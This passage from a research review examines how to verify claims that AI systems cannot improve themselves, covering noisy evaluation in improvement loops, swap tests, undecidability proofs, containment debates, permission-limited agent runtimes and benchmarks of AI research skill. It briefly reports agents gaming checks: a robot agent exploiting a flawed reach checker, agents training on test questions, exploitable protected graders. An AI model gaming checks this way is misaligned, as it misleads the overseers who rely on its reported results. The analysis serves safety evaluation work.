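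Research on agents that act in virtual or physical worlds has the same gap. The review *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) found no system whose developers had tested a revised improvement process against the unrevised one with the same starting point and budget.

### Selection among noisy scores

Chen and colleagues use three propositions to explain why product scores can mislead. The simplest concerns luck. Suppose a loop tests a starting system and then N proposed changes, none of which makes any difference. Each measured score r is the true score u plus a random error e:

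r = u + e

The loop accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the best version so far. Since the true scores are all equal, proposal number i wins only if its error is the largest of the i + 1 errors up to that point, which has a probability of 1/(i + 1). The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

On average, 99 useless proposals would produce 4.2 accepted "improvements". If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the final score will exceed the first by about 5 points on average. An audit on fresh tasks would show an average gain of zero.

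The calculation assumes independent errors. Real loops usually score every version on the same tasks, so the errors are partly correlated, which can shrink the false gain but doesn't eliminate it. In a small experiment in *Third Eye* (2026), picking the best of three updates and reporting the score used to pick it overstated the result by 2.09 percentage points.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often working self-improvement loops accept useless changes. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. The model could propose up to eight changes per round, and the loop judged them on the same 2,000 examples each time. The researchers then checked each accepted change on 50,000 separate examples and called it false if it brought no improvement there.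 They repeated the whole experiment 30 times for each acceptance rule.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes | False | Final gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version, keep the best scorer | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Edit one of the four best versions, keep the best scorer | 429 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Apply one very strict statistical test throughout | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

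REUSE, the researchers' own rule, reveals only whether a change was accepted, never the score, so the model has little information with which to tailor later proposals to the 2,000 examples. It also divides a fixed allowance for error among all the possible sequences of decisions, so later changes need stronger evidence. Even with 10,000 examples, the simple rule in the first row accepted 71 false changes, so a larger test set was no substitute for a rule like REUSE.

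The false changes did little harm here, since the simple rule and REUSE ended with almost the same gain. But up to a fifth of the accepted changes were worthless, so a count of accepted changes is poor evidence of improvement. The experiment covers one narrow task, and the rates could differ for coding agents or model training.

### Errors that the judge and the auditor share

Fresh tasks don't help if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Suppose the judge has a bias b, such as a liking for long and confident answers, and the auditor shares a fraction λ of it. Apart from random noise,

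judge's score = u + b

auditor's score = u + λb

and so, on average,

audited gain = true gain + λ × (increase in b).

If a loop doesn't improve the answers but raises the judge's bias in their favour by 10 points, an auditor with λ = 0.5 will report a gain of 5 points, while an auditor with λ = 0 will report no gain.

Chen and colleagues cite a study by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained on its own judgments. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the wrong answers, so using an auditor from a different model family may not be enough. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks the answers or a panel of experts.

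### When the system and the improver change together

If the system and its improver both change in every round, even a perfect audit of the system can't show whether the improver got better. Let g(s, I) be the average gain that improver I produces from system s with a fixed budget. A normal run measures the first improver's gain from the first system, g(S₀, I₀), and a later improver's gain from a later system, g(S₁, I₁). Comparing the improvers also requires the later improver's gain from the first system, g(S₀, I₁), which a normal run never produces.

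Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8, because B is easier to improve. A researcher who sees the earlier improver work only on A and the later one only on B will record a difference of 0.7, although the improvers are equally good. The opposite mistake is also possible, because gains can shrink as the system approaches a perfect score, even while the improver gets better. If each system is always paired with its own improver, rerunning the loop cannot separate the improver's effect from the system's.

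A swap test measures whether the improver has become better at improving systems. In an invented example, a system's score rises from 40 to 60 over many rounds. The researchers then make two copies of the starting system and give one to the original improver and the other to the latest improver, with the same budget for one round.

| Invented example | Start | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loop, many rounds | 40 | 60 | 20 |
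| Earlier improver, one round | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| Later improver, one round | 40 | 49 | 9 |

The system gained 20 points, but the improver gained only 1, the difference between 49 and 48. Most of the progress came from repeatedly applying an almost unchanged improver.

A difference that small may also be due to chance. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of 3 × √(2/n). Each improver needs 72 runs to reduce this to half a point, which makes a 1-point advantage equal to two standard errors. Few laboratories can do that many runs when each one takes days.

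The starting points must also match in more than their scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics, calls for the learner to begin with the same policy (its rules for acting), the same memory and the same statistics for scaling its inputs. The budgets must match too, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that two improvers can test the same number of candidates while using different amounts of resources. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adds two safeguards: the researchers fix the criteria for success before the comparison, and they don't count their own changes to the improver as self-improvement.

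### What swap tests have found

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that MetaRSI, a system that rewrites its own improver, passed a swap test. The original improver worked on one copy of a released version and the rewritten improver worked on another, with the same budget and sealed test data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* reports total gains after five periods of improvement of 20.7 points with the original improver and 26.2 with the updated ones. This is evidence of a better improver, but not of compounding, because the gain per period shrank in both cases.

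AIDE², a system in which one research agent rewrites another's code, produced a much better agent, but it is unclear whether the improver also got better. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report running the system for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. On four benchmarks not used in the run, the final agent matched or beat one that people had developed over two years.

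The researchers then tested whether a new agent could take over as the improver. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and had it try to improve itself. For comparison, the human-built agent that had been the improver in the original run also tried to improve it. Each improver made three attempts of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the new improver and 0.782 for the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the scores varied between attempts and more attempts would have cost too much.

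The new improver came close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. If that difference held up in further attempts, it would be a recursive gain by Sunehag's definition, since the same improvement would take less work. A swap test that compares only final scores would not detect it.

The result can also depend on the underlying model. Chen and colleagues report that in STOP, a program that rewrites its own code for improving programs, the rewritten improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5. A negative swap test with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model.

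### What a test of inability has to add

Weak evidence that a loop is recursive doesn't show that the system cannot improve itself. Chen and colleagues say their census doesn't show that current loops fail. Most of the studies in the census didn't run the decisive test.

Even a swap test that found no difference would not support the claim that a system cannot improve itself. In the invented example, the improver barely changed but the system gained 20 points, so a claim that the system could not improve itself by more than 2 points would be false. The swap test is needed only for the narrower claim that a system cannot improve itself recursively.

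Verifying that a system cannot improve itself requires held-out tasks, an independent grader, equal budgets for answering, and several runs of the whole loop. Comparing the loop with other uses of the same resources is less important. That comparison shows whether a gain is due to the loop, but a lasting gain refutes the inability claim even if a simpler search would also have found it.

Missing a real gain is now the more serious error, and some safeguards against false gains make it more likely. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect. With 2,000 test tasks, eight proposals per round, a 5% allowance for error, and old and new versions that get different results on a tenth of the tasks, that minimum is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round. It rises to 6.3 points in round 200 if the loop has accepted three changes by then, so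 REUSE would probably miss a 4-point improvement that late. Shared bias can also hide gains. If a judge and an auditor both favour long answers, a system that learns to be brief and correct will look worse than it is.

The verifier should therefore report the largest gain that is plausible given the data, as well as the measured gain. If the measured gain is 1 point but the data are compatible with 4, the verifier can't conclude that the gain is below a limit of 2. Similarly, if 20 independent runs all stay within the limit, the chance that a given run exceeds it could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 20 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that exceeds the limit.

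Testing only the last version can also hide a gain. Chen and colleagues describe DataFoundry, a system for preparing training data, which did best after two rounds. One more round cut its score on financial tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. Someone trying to improve the system would have stopped earlier, so the verifier should choose the best version on one set of tasks and measure it on another. *Third Eye* recommends also measuring what the next update achieves, because a score taken right after a change doesn't show how that change affects later ones.

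The verifier also needs to know that the test could have detected an improvement. One way is to insert a change known to help, such as a better editing tool, and check that the loop keeps it and the audit measures the gain. If either check fails, a finding of "no improvement" is not evidence that the system cannot improve itself.

Above all, the verifier has to make a serious attempt to get the loop to work. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested four self-improving agent systems on scientific research tasks. EvoScientist had a higher overall score in all six of its evolved versions, while SIA-H had a lower one in all six. A verifier who had tried only SIA-H would have concluded that the loop made things worse. The largest gain across the four systems was only 2.62%, but a better design might achieve more.

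A robotics study by Jiaming Wang, which Chen and colleagues recount, shows how a loop can fail for reasons other than the model's ability. Over 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task. The checking program counted an object as reached if the robot stopped anywhere within a sphere around it, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. People also had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every new skill the loop accepted. With a sound checker and more reliable software, the same model might have succeeded.

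Repairs to the improvement loop contaminate the result if the aim is to credit the system with its own progress, but they are necessary for verifying that it cannot improve itself. The verifier should fix broken tools, replace flawed graders, try several kinds of loop and several routes to improvement, and work as hard to bring out the model's full ability as a determined developer would. A log of that work lets others judge whether the loop failed because of the system or because the loop was poorly built.

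## What can be proved about self-improvement

The claim that an AI system cannot improve itself covers every action the system could take, and a test samples only some of them. A mathematical proof can cover them all, and the signatories of the Beijing red lines listed proofs among the evidence they would accept.

### Rice's theorem

Some questions about computer programs have no general solution. The best known is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that always answered correctly. They could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists.

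In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An algorithm can easily decide questions about a program's description, such as whether the code is shorter than 100 lines.

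The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Take any program T that cannot affect anything outside itself, and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run T.
2. Install a better version of this program.

For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then improves itself. The new program improves itself if T stops, and otherwise never reaches that step. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it will improve itself would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

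### All programs or one program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses this construction, with a harmful action as the second step, to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. To apply this result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. It concludes that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem, though it accepts that approximate methods might work with a small error rate. It also argues from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

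*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputed the many news reports that took the original paper to mean nobody can design a safe advanced AI. It argued that engineers need to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

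The two sides disagree about whether a useful AI can belong to a class of programs that people know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it couldn't, because problems such as epidemics and climate change require a general program that takes in the state of the world. CSER answered that those problems are not arbitrary, and that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subprograms. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems from a finite set of operations already proved safe, and requiring every run to end.

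CSER is right that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular system. But a ban on running arbitrary subprograms would exclude coding agents, which are useful because they write and run new programs. For these agents, limiting resources is a better way to avoid the theorem. An inability claim specifies a budget and a period, so the system can take only a finite number of steps, and a checker could in principle try every possibility.

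A model that writes 1,000-word pieces, choosing each word from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000 possible outputs, which is far too many to check in practice. Gumbau Mezquita makes the general point that safety is decidable for a single fixed, finite system, but the computation is intractably long in the worst case.

A system's safety certificate may also no longer apply once the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system with a certified safety property, whether the property will survive the system's next change to itself. This result is Rice's theorem applied to the change instead of the system. It may still be possible to verify that the property will survive in a particular system whose designers have restricted the changes it can make.

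### Checking each change

Many self-improving systems have a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and a better one would output 1. Someone who knows the gate's code can propose a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong either way, because it accepts the program only when the program is no improvement. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, because one could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and turn the random gate into a predictable one.

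Moser and colleagues also consider a search program that examines a source of proposals and either returns an improvement or reports that there is none. A reliable report of "none" would be an inability certificate for that source. They prove that no search program can be reliable for every source, even if it can read the source's code.

The guarantee holds again if the number of proposals is finite and each evaluation has a time limit, since the search program can then try every proposal. But the certificate covers only the score within the time limit, so a change whose benefits appear later would go unnoticed. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each raise the time-limited score while lowering the true one. They checked their main theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof.

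### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The machine has an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Its programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the environment, the goal and the resources each operation uses.

The proof searcher tests pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof, looking for a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that the current candidate gives a higher expected reward than waiting. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may also change the proof searcher.

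A Gödel machine that never changes itself may still be improvable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, and that limits on time and memory will make it miss others.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) notes that the Gödel machine had still not been implemented a decade after its publication. Searching for useful rewrites probably takes too much computation, and each proof must also cover the effects of all later rewrites. Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants.

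*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) combines proof and testing. AI agents rewrite functions to run faster and prove in Lean that each new version gives the same output as the original for every input. The proofs cover only this equivalence, so the researchers still had to measure the speed. On one benchmark, the agents produced verified improvements for 156 of 189 functions. The median speed-up was only 1.12 times, although some functions became much faster.

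### Arguments that self-improvement is impossible

Another argument is statistical. Generative models that train on their own output over many rounds tend to lose the rarer parts of what they have learned, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a model mentions a fact in one text out of 1,000, and its successor trains on 1,000 of the model's texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If the fact is missing from the successor's training data, the successor cannot pass it on to the next model.

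Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, turns this into a mathematical model. Each new model learns to imitate a mixture:

training data = α × outside signal + (1 − α) × the previous model's output

If α is zero, the variety of the output shrinks with each round. If α falls towards zero, random errors also accumulate, because the pull back towards the truth weakens. But if α stays above some fixed positive level, an idealised model with unlimited capacity converges on the true distribution of the data.

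A blogger summarised Zenil's results under the headline "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* objects that the headline leaves out the assumptions. Zenil's paper states that the results don't show that every form of recursive self-improvement collapses.

The proof assumes that the model learns by imitating its training data and that the outside signal fades away. Zenil counts fresh data, feedback from an environment, simulator results, and output approved by an outside checker as outside signals. Working systems usually have at least one of these. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), for example, agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems, but only Lean checks whether a proof is valid.

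| System | Does it train on its own output? | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Yes | Known answers to the questions |
| SEAL | Yes | Passages, questions and answers from people |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No, its weights stay fixed | Programming tests |
| AlphaEvolve | No, it searches for better programs | A program that scores each candidate |
| Self-modifying proof agents | No, they rewrite their methods | Lean's verdict on each proof |

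Zenil replies that predictions of an intelligence explosion describe systems that need less and less outside input, so α must approach zero. This reply confuses independence from people with independence from the world. An agent can test its code on a computer without human help, but each test result is still an outside signal by Zenil's definition.

Zenil's doubts about checkers are more persuasive. Outside formal settings such as board games and mathematics, no perfect checker exists. A trained model used as a judge can degrade, and a system can learn to exploit a simple scoring rule. Chenyu Zhou's experiment with a model that judged its own answers supports this concern. But Zenil's theorems don't model imperfect checkers, so they don't show how much a system could improve with a good but imperfect one.

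The theorems also concern the long run. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) warns against confusing recursive improvement with unbounded improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. But a loop can exceed the limit stated in an inability claim before it levels off.

### Proofs about permissions

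Researchers have had more success proving what a system has permission to do. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from Amazon, which is software that runs AI agents and carries out their requests. The team wrote it in Lean so they could prove theorems about parts of the code that actually runs.

A person first writes a grant, a list of what the agent may do, such as edit certain folders or contact certain websites. The runtime then issues a digital token for each permission. Any operation that touches files, the network or other programs requires the matching token, and the agent cannot make tokens itself. A malicious web page might cause the model to request a forbidden action, but the request would fail.

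Agents can also write new tools for themselves. For example, an agent that keeps searching files for unfinished work can write a program to do the search. When the agent next starts, the runtime checks the program's form and the permissions it declares, and offers the program as a tool only if the agent already holds the necessary tokens. The agent then needs the model only to interpret the result, not to read each file.

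| What Eisenach and colleagues proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that leads outside the agent's folders | Links inside those folders that point elsewhere, which the runtime checks separately |
| When an agent creates a helper, the helper's permissions don't exceed the agent's own | Permissions that a person grants later |
| An agent and all its helpers cannot exceed the agent's budget of calls to the model | Anything beyond a single round of lending from that budget |
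| A self-written tool that passes the checks names only approved operations | Operations that it reaches indirectly, and harm that its code might do while loading |

Eisenach and colleagues argue that the parts of the runtime work together safely, but they haven't proved a theorem about the runtime as a whole. They also have to trust the Lean compiler, the operating system and several other programs.

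These theorems help establish the permissions and budget in an inability claim, but not the limit on the gain. L3M is designed to let agents become more capable without acquiring more authority. Eisenach and colleagues describe how one agent could improve others by comparing versions of their tools and instructions, but they report no measured gains.

A proof about permissions could support an inability claim directly if it showed that nothing the system does carries over to later tasks. This was true of the calculator program that could only read its table, but not of an L3M agent, which can always write to its own folders and so accumulate notes and tools.

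### Protected parts

Self-improving systems often keep their graders and safety rules in a part that the agent cannot edit. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The software around it rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because comparing two files doesn't require predicting what either will do when run.

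Protecting a grader also preserves its flaws. In the Infinity Machine, two operator-written graders had flaws that an agent could exploit, and fixing them took the operators a full round of improvement.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof of the core safety rules that the developers kept unchanged over six releases. They also ran the checker on deliberately broken versions to confirm that it could detect violations. However, the proof covers a simplified model of the system, so it applies to the real software only as far as the model matches it. Pu and colleagues warn that changing the improvement process can also invalidate earlier verification.

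Proofs can constrain an agent's behaviour as well as its files. *SEVerA* (Singh, 2026) describes a method for generating agents that must satisfy a formal specification on every input and are otherwise made as useful as possible. The specification sets a minimum standard for the agents' behaviour but does not limit their ability.

### Proofs about a network's skill

Proving something about the skill stored in a network's weights is much harder. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this with very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task was to pick the largest number from a short list.

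Running a network on every possible input can prove how accurate it is. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs. Gross and colleagues instead worked out how the network finds the largest number and used this to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. Better explanations of the network gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

The networks had only one layer and lacked standard components of full-size language models. Even so, the small parts of each network's behaviour that the researchers couldn't explain added up and weakened the bounds. They named this as a key obstacle to progress. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that used the method, but presents it as a way to judge explanations of networks, not to certify large models.

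Gross and colleagues also proved a lower bound on a network's score, but verifying that a system is incapable of something requires an upper bound. An upper bound for one fixed network would still not be enough, because the network might score higher with a better scaffold or after further training.

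## Tests of skill at AI research

Nobody can yet prove an upper limit on a large model's skill, so researchers measure the skill instead. They reason that building a better AI system takes skill at AI research, so a system without that skill probably cannot build a better successor. This reasoning holds only if the tests cover the work that matters and no route to self-improvement avoids that work.

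A system can improve itself without research skill. GPT-J could not have planned a research project, yet it improved through STaR because people had designed the procedure. Tests of research skill are therefore informative about systems that must devise their own improvements, but much less so about systems that are given a ready-made improvement procedure.

In 2024, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, an early test of this kind made up of research engineering tasks in machine learning. METR later included these tasks in a broader suite of software tasks, which it has since enlarged from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026).

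### Improving a working solution

The most direct recent test is RSI Bench, which the company Scale AI released on 2 December 2026. As Yi and Gosai (2026) explain in *Introducing RSI Bench*, about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks in 10 areas of AI development. The areas include choosing training data, designing model architectures, making models cheaper to run and building better evaluators. Each attempt has four steps:

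1. The agent receives instructions, code, data, models, a working solution called the baseline, and a script for checking its progress. It can use up to 12 H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour on a single H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.
2. The agent edits the code, trains models and measures the results as often as it likes.
3. When the agent stops or the time runs out, it submits its method, a recipe for reproducing it and a written summary.
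4. A separate, clean system scores the submission on a hidden test.

The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes:

share closed = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

In one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems. An agent that reaches 74% has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A submission that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100%, and an invalid one gets zero.

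Yi and Gosai gave 13 leading models three attempts at every task and averaged the scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, closing 29.7% of the gap, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. Three other models closed about a quarter. The agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

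Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They did not run a self-improvement loop, so their conclusion depends on their hypothesis that agents "at least need to be proficient at these tasks" to achieve recursive self-improvement. They don't say what score counts as proficient. Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9% of the gap.

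RSI Bench is better suited to ranking models than to showing what they cannot do. Two researchers at Scale check that leading models still find each task hard before it enters the benchmark, which keeps average scores low. Each model used only one scaffold. Averaging the attempts also hides what a developer could gain by keeping the best one. If an agent scores −30%, 0% and 60% in three attempts, its average is 10%, but the developer has a solution that closes 60% of the gap.

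The agents sometimes failed because they stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts, which better instructions or a better scaffold might correct. Yi and Gosai give no human scores, so it is unclear whether an expert with the same resources would close more than 29.7% of the gap.

*PostTrainBench* tests a whole stage of development, post-training, rather than a single problem within it. An agent receives a small model that has only been pre-trained, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and a target benchmark in a field such as mathematics, programming or health. The agent has 10 hours on one H100 to post-train the model for that benchmark. It can search the web, collect data and use any method, but it cannot train on the test questions or substitute another model.

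The models that the best agent post-trained scored 23.2% overall, compared with 51.1% for the versions their developers post-trained. These results date from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Several stronger models have come out since, so the results are poor evidence of what current agents cannot do.

Even those older agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow target. *PostTrainBench* reports that GPT-5.1 Codex Max post-trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison favours the agent in one respect, since Google had to prepare its model for many uses. But an inability claim covers a particular set of tasks, and if that set had included this one, the agent's result would have counted as a large gain. Some agents also broke the rules, for example by training on the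 test questions.

### Small gains and the theoretical best

RSI Bench measures each result against a theoretical best, such as perfect accuracy. This keeps the scale fixed as models improve and allows it to measure models that surpass people. But an improvement that closes little of the gap to that best can still be valuable.

Pre-training shows why. Researchers usually measure it by the loss, a number that falls as a model's predictions improve. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. If a task nevertheless treats zero as the best possible result, an agent that closes 6.2% of the gap has cut the loss by 6.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by 5%. The number of doublings that would achieve the same cut as the agent is

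log(1 − 0.062) / log(1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.25.

The agent's method would then be equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much computing power. A company would value such a method highly, even though 6.2% looks like a failing score.

Small gains can also compound. If each round of work closes a share f of the remaining gap, then after n rounds the total share closed is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 6.2%, ten rounds would close 47% of the gap. This estimate is optimistic, because later improvements are often harder to find and separate improvements may not work together. RSI Bench cannot measure how much the gains would compound, because every attempt starts from the original baseline.

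The theoretical best is thus a reasonable yardstick for comparing models, but a poor one for deciding whether a gain matters. For an inability claim, the relevant comparison is between the gain and the claim's stated limit. In Yi and Gosai's example, the rise from 11% to 74% is a gain of 63 percentage points, far above a limit of 2.

### Time horizons

METR measures models against people. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success at a task that takes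 people t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year. METR needed longer tasks because its earlier suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

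In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that took 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with task length. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 minutes and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

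A 50% chance of success is too high a threshold for an inability claim. A model with a horizon of 27 hours and a β of 0.6 would still have a 20% chance of completing a task that takes people 270 hours. In ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success would be 89%, and one success is enough when a program can check the answer.

In practice, an agent's attempts at the same task are correlated, which reduces the benefit of trying again. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, using a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would mainly help with that last group. A tester who wants to show inability should therefore report results after many attempts as well as the 50% horizon.

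METR's November update also covered work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

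A test from August 2026 found a similar weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had largely agreed. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. The test treats the researchers' opinions as the correct answers, so a model could lose points for being right about a proposal that the researchers misjudged.

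### Designing experiments

A model might fail at research because it has bad ideas or because it writes bad code, and most tests cannot distinguish the two. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by having the model under test describe experiments and interpret the results, while a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight tasks, including choosing pre-training data and defending models against hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100.

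Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts worked with the same coding agent and budget, and the best expert attempt on each task was the standard for judging models. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient with computing time.

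Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a figure of only 0.03. The growth rate depends heavily on the measure, even within the same runs:

| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Efficiency with computing time, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months |
| Efficiency with computing time, since December 2025 | 3.0 months |
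| Final score relative to the expert, whole period | 14.6 months |

Recent models reach good results much sooner, but their final results are improving more slowly. Both measures matter because an inability claim specifies a maximum gain in score within a given budget. As models become more efficient, they can make more progress on the same budget, so a 40-hour limit restricts each new model less.

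Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. They found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs either. The experts' submissions also had no new components: 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. The models surpassed the experts without inventing anything, so a lack of invention doesn't show that a system cannot make useful improvements. Invention may matter more over several generations of models, if known ideas run out.

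On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had the scoring information, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts who lacked it.

The models were also worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a result was real. Those experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a self-improvement loop, failing to repeat experiments would lead to more false improvements like those Sun and colleagues counted.

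Even the 2.3 figure may understate what Opus 5.5 could do. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to improve the software around the models. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the confidence interval includes no improvement.

### From short tasks to long projects

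The tests differ in what they measure, but in all of them people choose the problem.

| Test | Size of a task | What the agent receives | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
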